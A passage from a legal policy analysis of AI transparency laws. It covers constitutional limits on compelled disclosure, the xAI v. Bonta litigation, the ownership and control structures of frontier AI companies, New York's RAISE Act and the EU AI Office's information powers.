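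The total-loss argument would make almost any compulsory publication of a trade secret a taking, however good the reason for it. The outcome depends largely on what a court treats as the property. If the puzzle test is worth $30 million to a company worth $300 billion, publication destroys all of the property when the property is the test, but perhaps only a hundredth of one per cent when it is everything the company knows about building models. Hattingh doubts that courts will accept the argument for trade secrets, and points out that it fits them awkwardly because in a classic taking the government acquires the owner's land, whereas a published secret ceases to exist.

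### Applying the Penn Central factors to a safety disclosure

Suppose a state required the company to disclose the premise of its puzzle test, either to everyone or only to a regulator.

| Factor | Publication | Confidential report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | The company loses the secret and its lead over rivals | Small, unless the regulator leaks the secret or uses it to help a rival |
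| Investment-backed expectations | Strong if the company developed the test while it had a right to redact it; weak if lawmakers had already announced a duty to publish | Weak, since companies in other industries already submit secret data to regulators |
| Character of the government's action | The state acts to prevent mass deaths, but destroys the secret in doing so | The state inspects the secret and the company keeps it |
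| Likely result | Uncertain | Probably no taking |

The outcome of a challenge to publication may depend on when the company invested in the test. If it spent $30 million on the test in 2026, when SB 53 let it redact trade secrets, and California abolished this right in 2028, the company would argue that it had relied on the law. California would reply that a right to redact one kind of document is not a promise of permanent secrecy. That reply would be persuasive if the court looked for an explicit promise, like the one in *Monsanto*, but less so if it accepted a mere tradition, as in *Philip Morris*. A company that began work on a test in 2029 would have a much weaker claim.

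This is why Hattingh wants states to adopt the public-interest exception early. Every year in which companies may redact any trade secret, even those important to safety, makes their expectation of secrecy more reasonable. The argument is sound but easy to overstate, because frontier AI has only a short legal tradition and companies can see that lawmakers are still revising the rules.

The state's purpose is a strong point in its favour but would not decide the case, since Massachusetts also acted to protect public health and lost. A state would have a better case if it could show that publication was necessary, which is difficult when a confidential report would have given officials the same information.

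Confidential disclosure also carries two constitutional risks. In *Monsanto*, the government's use of the data to approve competing products was part of the constitutional problem, even if no competitor saw the data. A regulator that learned about the puzzle test in confidence and then told every other developer to use it might likewise owe the inventor compensation. A promise of confidentiality can also bind the state later. If California or New York decided to publish old incident reports and internal-use summaries in full, companies could argue that the exemption from public records laws had assured them of secrecy, much as federal law had assured Monsanto.

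### Compelled speech

A disclosure law also makes a company say something, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts examine such laws with different degrees of strictness:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to much regulation of commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. This test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980).
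- Under *Zauderer* (1985), the most lenient test, a state may require factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures if they are justified and not unduly burdensome.

Disputes over compelled disclosure are usually about which legal test applies. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. It refused to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test because abortion is a controversial topic. According to Lawfare, companies have since been able to argue that even a factual disclosure deserves stricter review if its subject is controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen.

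A frontier developer could make a similar argument against SB 53. The state defines catastrophic risk, and a company must describe how it handles that risk even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. California could answer that the company is describing its own product tests. A test result or the date of a security breach is plainly factual, but a forecast of how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster is partly an opinion.

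### xAI v. Bonta

The first major court case on these questions concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. Unlike SB 53, it covers companies of any size and has no exception for trade secrets. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and those made only for national defence.

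The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and kinds of data points, whether the company bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the company cleaned it, when the company collected and first used it, and whether the company used synthetic data. The law contains no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

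xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. It published a short summary of its own the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but feared that the state would demand more. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without going to court. xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

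xAI argued that the law was both a per se taking and a taking under *Penn Central*. It said its secret was its choice of datasets and how it used them. In January 2026 Hattingh predicted that xAI would struggle to show that the law required it to disclose this secret. If xAI had invented a new way to filter data, for example, it could report that it filtered its data without explaining how.

Hattingh also thought the *Penn Central* factors favoured California. A high-level summary would probably do xAI little economic harm. The public could use one to spot biases, gaps in a model's knowledge or test questions that had leaked into the training data. And xAI could hardly have expected a new industry to stay unregulated, especially in a state that already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. The weakest part of California's position was that the law covered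 systems offered as far back as 2022. California could say that disclosure was a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that had offered a system in 2022 could no longer avoid that condition by choosing not to offer it.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that xAI could bring the case, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement, and that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or of an unusual size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. The judge criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The takings claim therefore failed at the first step, and the court did not have to decide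 whether publication destroys all of a secret's value.

xAI could repair this by describing its secrets more specifically, under seal if necessary. The ruling therefore offers little comfort to a state that wants to compel a detailed disclosure. A developer objecting to the publication of its puzzle test could say exactly what the secret was and what it was worth.

xAI did better on compelled speech. According to PPC Land, the judge regarded AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, which in the Ninth Circuit generally triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that it probably was commercial, because the summaries help people decide whether to use one AI system or another, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. He did not believe that the summaries would be useless to consumers, but said the record was too thin to show whether the law went further than necessary.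 xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough for an injunction. The vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

For these reasons, compelled speech may be a bigger obstacle than takings, at least for laws requiring high-level disclosures. This casts some doubt on the view in Hattingh's 2025 article that takings are the bigger obstacle to disclosure laws. A company can object that being required to publish a general summary is compelled speech, even if the summary reveals no secret. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, but that does not resolve this objection.

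xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported the filing in May). It also argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replied that xAI still had not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

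Two groups supported California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed its brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The label comparison fits some of the 12 topics better than others. Whether a dataset contains personal information is a simple fact, but how much a company must say about the dataset's purpose or processing is less clear.

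The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so even a victory for xAI would leave the constitutional claims open.

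Judges may uphold some parts of a disclosure scheme and block others. In November 2026, the same appeals court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges treated AI similarly, a duty to publish test results might be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to publish an assessment of future risk.

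### Drafting disclosure laws that survive a challenge

Lawmakers can avoid much of the constitutional risk by separating what the public must know from what only a regulator needs to know. They could require companies to publish the kind of test they ran, its result and its known error rate, and to send the method to a regulator in confidence. The published part would contain few trade secrets, and the company would not lose the secrets it shared with the regulator. Reports to the government may also be safer under the First Amendment, since Judge Bernal distinguished them from disclosures made directly to the public.

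A law should also make clear from the start what the state may later publish. Musser draws this lesson from *Monsanto*, where the outcome depended on whether the government had promised secrecy when it received the data. A state could promise nothing, but companies would then have more reason to tell it as little as possible. A better law might guarantee secrecy for technical methods but let the state publish certain facts, such as the existence of a dangerous capability, under stated conditions. The rule should apply only to information that companies submit after it takes effect, to avoid the problem AB 2013 created by reaching back to 2022.

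States can strengthen their legal position by making disclosure a condition of something the company wants, such as a licence or protection from some lawsuits. New York already has a suitable mechanism in its registration duty, and the state's new office can consider further reporting and publication requirements. Musser warns that legal scholars disagree about how far this approach works. Some argue that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine bars the government from making a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence.

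If a law may take trade secrets, it should provide a way to compensate their owners. The Massachusetts tobacco law had none, and the court invalidated the whole statute. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* required companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Compensation can also be good policy. If publishing the puzzle test cost its inventor $30 million but saved each of five rivals $10 million in testing, the rivals' savings would exceed the compensation by $20 million, before counting any gain in safety. But secrets are difficult to value, and the inventor has an incentive to exaggerate.

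Legislators should explain whom the information is for and require companies to disclose only facts. Judge Bernal relied on the California Legislature's statement that AB 2013 would help people make informed decisions about AI systems. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 focus more on public safety and the government's need for information than on customers' choices, so a court might be less willing to treat the public documents that SB 53 requires as commercial speech. But the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger than its interest in helping people choose AI systems, and this would help the state under any of the three tests.

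Finally, a state may have to defend even a well-drafted law in court. Musser points out that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without compensation, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health. A state would struggle to describe the yearly update of a safety framework as an emergency. It could much more easily use that ground to justify an order to reveal a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in several companies' models.

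## Ownership and control of AI companies

It is often hard to work out who controls a frontier developer, even though a company can rarely claim that its owners' names are a trade secret. A regulator needs to know who owns the company, who can overrule its decisions about safety, and which legal entity is liable for a breach. In a small firm, the same person may own and run the business, but the structure of a frontier developer can be more complicated. A large investor may have no vote, people with no financial stake may choose most of the directors, and the subsidiary that trained the model may have no money to pay a fine.

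### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft received about 27 per cent in the restructuring but no comparable power over the board.

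Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether to release it. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. An agreement with California's Attorney General lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

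Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the prospect of profit may sway them. OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

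The agreement may not be permanent. An expert told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Outsiders also cannot see how the committee uses its power. If it never halts a release, they cannot tell whether every model was safe enough or the committee lacked the information to object.

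### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's own directors have complained that they were not kept informed. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave examples in a May 2024 interview. She said that the board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

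According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review attributed the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check Toner's account against the evidence. If she is right, directors with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive did not know basic facts about the company. A regulator should therefore not treat a board's assurance as proof. It can ask which documents the directors saw and compare them with the company's internal records.

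Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pressed for his return. He came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Neither the employees nor the investors had a vote, so a regulator that knew only the formal voting rights would have predicted the wrong result.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. They separate voting power from financial interest almost completely:

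| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, at most | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
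| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It has five seats, one of them vacant in October 2026, and the trustees choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders in practice choose the other three through their Class F share.

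The trust's majority is less secure than this suggests. The trust has to designate one of its four directors as a special case. If it nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Before the listing, the chief executive could also break a tied board vote. If that rule still applies, an empty seventh seat would favour the founders.

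The balance may shift as the founders leave, because their Class F share can expire and the trust's share cannot. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left at Anthropic for 90 days. Until then, if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

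It is unclear who at Anthropic can stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that decisions about dangerous releases go to the board.

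*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's original design, under which it is entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, these actions include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. With enough notice, the trust could use its directors to try to prevent the transfer.

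Outsiders long had to guess at the limits of the trust's power. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Outsiders could not check the exact terms because, as loops noted, the trust agreement was still private on 7 October, as were an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement to which the trust was apparently a party. A regulator would have needed all three to know whether the trust could survive a dispute with investors.

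### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has a simpler ownership structure, with no outside investors negotiating for seats on its board. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. Google and the laboratory both belong to Alphabet, a listed company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

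It is hard to find out who can overrule DeepMind on safety. Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought the laboratory, but never published the members' names. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Google's safety framework has since given internal councils a role in reviewing dangerous capabilities. Alphabet's shareholders cannot tell from its financial reports whether a council has ever stopped a launch.

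xAI's structure has changed several times since Elon Musk founded it in 2023. It was originally a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status by May 2024, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026. Its 2025 risk framework gave employees responsibility for particular risks, but described no independent committee with the power to overrule Musk.

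### What securities filings reveal

Alphabet has long been publicly traded. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but it submitted draft paperwork for an initial public offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). SEC staff can review such a draft before investors see it.

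| Company | Voting rights | Investors' rights | Oversight of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's power over directors is public | Most contracts are private | The committee's powers are public; its deliberations are not |
| Anthropic | Public since the October filing | Several important agreements are public | The trust's role is public; the final say over releases is unclear |
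| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's are public | Alphabet reports its own shareholders' rights | Google names internal councils but does not publish their deliberations |
| xAI | SpaceX's are public | SpaceX must file its material contracts | Responsibility lies with employees whom the framework does not name |

A stock market listing can reveal much about who funds and controls an AI company. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing disclose that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, that Amazon caps its stake at 12 per cent, and that chief executive Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The revenue targets matter for safety because a company that delays a release may miss them, so Google would have influence over release decisions without casting a vote.

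Securities law serves investors, and it doesn't require companies to file everything a regulator might want to read, such as the minutes of safety meetings. Companies may also redact some terms from the contracts they file. Holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares generally have to report their stakes, but this doesn't apply to non-voting shares such as Anthropic's Class N. An investor could therefore own a large part of the company's value without filing such a report.

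### Why companies choose complex structures

Most of these arrangements have legitimate purposes. A frontier developer needs enormous sums for computing power, and a founder or non-profit that raised the money by selling ordinary shares would soon lose control. A company that wants to delay a profitable release also needs directors whom investors cannot easily replace. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a further reason. A public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so, and the trust was meant to provide that accountability.

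Non-voting shares can also benefit the public, because they let a developer raise money from suppliers such as Amazon or Google without giving them control. Subsidiaries have ordinary uses too, such as employing people abroad, sharing a project with a partner or keeping the debts of a risky business separate.

Unequal voting rights are also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because the most promising companies can demand unequal voting rights, and the returns don't measure safety. But a regulator would be wrong to treat a complicated structure as evidence of bad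 faith.

### New York's ownership statement

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a statement about themselves from 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature requires it to contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and its offices in New York;
- its beneficial owners, meaning those who ultimately hold an interest in it;
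- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the authorities' inquiries about the act.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer's ownership statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did so at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only current beneficial owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the facts materially change.

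The filing gives the state a contact and a named company to hold responsible. The list of former owners could also reveal an investor who shaped the developer's early decisions and then sold its stake. The act requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but is unclear on whether the office should also publish the owners' names.

If Anthropic had remained private, it would have had to name every owner of 5 per cent or more. Now that it is listed, the threshold is 50 per cent, and it may have nobody to name. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 per cent, and all seven together own about 10 per cent. Their joint company holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote but no financial interest, and the act doesn't say whether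 "interest" means votes, money or either. Anthropic's disclosure might not mention the trust that chooses most of its directors.

The thresholds are also unclear for a laboratory inside a listed group. Google DeepMind and xAI are not publicly traded but their parents are, so on a literal reading both the 5 per cent rule and the 50 per cent rule could apply. The office should settle this before companies file.

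Ownership is only one source of control. The statement need not mention a contract that lets an investor veto the budget, a loan that falls due if the company delays a product, or an agreement to buy computing power from a single supplier. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A supplier that can slow down a training run may have more influence than a shareholder with 6 per cent, but if the company is private, it would have to list only the shareholder.

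The office could correct much of this without a new law. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's office has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. The office could ask for voting agreements, investors' vetoes, large computing contracts and the name of whoever has the final say on releasing a model.

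A company that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1,000 about every half second. The state may also be able to impose the act's much larger general penalties, which Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets as covering a failure to file.

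### A subsidiary with no revenue

The heavier duties apply only above the $500 million revenue threshold, so a corporate group could try to avoid them by developing its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. Suppose an advertising company with $4 billion in yearly revenue creates a wholly owned laboratory with no customers. The laboratory starts a training run that will use 3 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer from the day training begins, but its own revenue is zero.

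The affiliate rule defeats this plan. Because the parent controls the laboratory, the two are affiliates and the state adds their revenues together:

$0 + $4 billion > $500 million

The laboratory is therefore a large frontier developer. The group would not escape by putting two holding companies between the parent and the laboratory, because the rule also covers indirect control. The result becomes less certain as the parent's control becomes less formal:

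| Relationship between the group and the laboratory | Does the group's revenue count? |
|---|---|
| The group owns 51% of the votes | Almost certainly |
| The same person controls both companies | Yes |
| The group owns 40% and a contract lets it choose the managers | Probably, if control by contract is enough |
| The group owns 20%, supplies all the computing power and has an exclusive licence to the model | Uncertain, and probably not without a power to direct the laboratory |
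| The group sells the laboratory to independent owners just before the year ends | Unclear |

The act does not define control. Federal securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contract or other means. If New York adopted this definition, the 40 per cent owner would have control. The exclusive customer might not, because the ability to ruin a laboratory by withdrawing computing power is different from a right to run it. The sale raises a timing problem because the act uses the previous year's revenue but does not specify whether a company that was an affiliate only in that year still counts.

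A group could also divide the training. Suppose one subsidiary uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a base model and another uses 0.7 × 10^26 to improve it. The finished model is above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, because the act counts both the original training and later modifications. The second subsidiary is probably a frontier developer. The affiliate rule would not make the first subsidiary one too, because it combines revenue, not computing power. But New York could treat the two subsidiaries as one developer, because its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert.

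Even when the rule works, the parent may not have to pay any penalties. The rule determines the laboratory's size, but the penalties apply to the developer, and American courts normally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. If the laboratory rents its chips from the parent and keeps little cash, the state may win a penalty it cannot collect. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if a group had purposely and unreasonably arranged its structure to avoid liability. New York's act has no such provision and expressly lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

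### The Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships

A regulator that can demand contracts can learn far more than it could from a list of owners. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of a violation. The FTC asked for the companies' agreements and the reasons behind them. It also asked how the partnerships worked in practice, including their influence on product releases, any governance or oversight rights, and the topics of regular meetings.

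*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud providers received substantial equity or revenue-sharing rights, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and some cloud providers gained access to sensitive technical and business information.

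Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a private developer for 4 per cent of its shares, and the developer promises to spend $8 billion of the money on the investor's servers. The developer would not have to name the investor, because the stake is below New York's 5 per cent threshold. Answers to the FTC's questions would reveal the investment, the spending commitment and any right the investor has to be consulted before a release.

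The FTC was looking for harm to competition, so its study did not establish whether a partner had ever pressed a developer to weaken a safeguard. The study also took a year, and contracts can change faster than that. OpenAI restructured its relationship with Microsoft nine months after the report appeared. An AI regulator using the same method would need to add questions about safety decisions and require companies to report important contract changes as they happen.

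## Confidential access for regulators

The Federal Trade Commission could study the AI partnerships without publishing the contracts. Congress lets it demand documents from companies but restricts it from disclosing their trade secrets, according to *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a guide by the law firm Baker Botts. A trade secret normally stays legally protected when a company gives it to a regulator under such restrictions.

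An arrangement of this kind has four parts:

- a power to demand information that the company has not volunteered, with a penalty for refusing or misleading the authority;
- a duty to protect the information from competitors, thieves and the public;
- limits on what officials may use it for and whom they may give it to;
- penalties for officials who leak it.

In the earlier example of a secret puzzle test, if an official learned the premise, a limit on use would stop them from recommending the puzzle to the inventor's rivals.

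An authority needs both the power to demand documents and the ability to protect them. Companies have a reason to write less down if the authority can demand their documents but cannot protect them, and without the power to demand documents, it has only what companies choose to send.

| Part | European Union (general-purpose models) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand | Documents, further information and access to the model | Scheduled summaries, incident reports and an ownership statement; the office may consider adding more by rule |
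| Duty to protect | Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential and secure their computers | Only authorised staff may see internal-use reports; certain reports are exempt from public records law |
| Limits on use | Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it | None in the act, which allows transfer to other government bodies |
| Penalties for leaks | Professional secrecy under the EU treaties; outside experts can lose their appointment | None in the act |

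### What the European Commission can demand

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only engage informally with providers of general-purpose models. Since then, it has been able to compel them to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for information.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the act requires a provider to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

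If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies that evaluators may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, which would let them test the model without its filters.

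The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the company might read the test questions and train its next model on them.

Once it has evidence, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach.

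The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If concealing a bad test result were worth €50 million to this company, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of punishment was above one in twelve, but New York's much lower caps would not.

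The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models still do not let Commission officials enter a company's offices for an inspection, although the EU's Digital Services Act lets them do so for very large online platforms. It is also doubtful whether the provisions cover models that a company never releases, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it might argue that the Commission cannot demand access to a model it does not plan to sell.

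### The Code of Practice and the first months of enforcement

The Commission should receive much of its information without making a formal request. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and, by the time they release a model that poses systemic risk, a report on that model. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one is hurt.

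The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it. A company that has not signed must still obey the act, and the Commission can request much of the same information under Article 91.

The Commission has so far described only informal enforcement. The AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It regards these dialogues as its first tool and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish its requests for information, so it may have made some without announcing them.

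The AI Omnibus, a 2026 EU law, also amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to WSGR, it did not change the start date of the powers over general-purpose models.

### Does the confidentiality rule favour companies?

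In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 article on the University of Oxford's law blog, Gauci argues that Article 78 of the AI Act favours companies. According to Gauci, regulators may obtain only what is "strictly necessary", and a company can often delay or obstruct them just by claiming that information is confidential. Authorities would then have to go to court to see the evidence.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Nothing in the article lets a company withhold a document from the Commission because it is secret. Article 91 requires a provider to supply the information the Commission requests, and an incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

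Gauci also quotes Article 78 as providing that confidentiality must not "prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but these words are not in the article. The article lists effective inspections, investigations and audits among the interests that confidentiality should protect, which helps an authority keep its own inquiry secret.

Gauci also criticized the act for having no detailed procedure for handling secrets in a dispute, such as secure rooms or a restricted group of readers. The implementing regulation now provides one for general-purpose models, so this criticism is weaker than it was in 2025. Suppose the Commission accuses company A of a breach and its evidence includes documents from company B, a rival. Company A must be able to defend itself, but its engineers should not read B's secrets. The Commission can show the unredacted documents to named outside lawyers, economists and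 technical experts whom A has hired, if necessary only on the Commission's premises. They may not pass the contents to A or use them for anything but the case. Any of them who takes a job with A or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

This procedure doesn't help the national authorities that will supervise high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Gauci's criticism may still apply to those authorities when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

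The phrase "strictly necessary" remains a problem for every authority, because an authority may have to justify requesting documents it has never seen. If the Commission suspects that a company has hidden a failed test and asks for all tests from the past six months, the company could reply that only three are relevant. The Commission could reduce this difficulty by first asking for a list of every test, with its date and subject, and then choosing from it. The duty to delete data is also a problem, because if the Commission deleted a company's 2026 test results after closing an inquiry, it could not compare them with the results for a later model.

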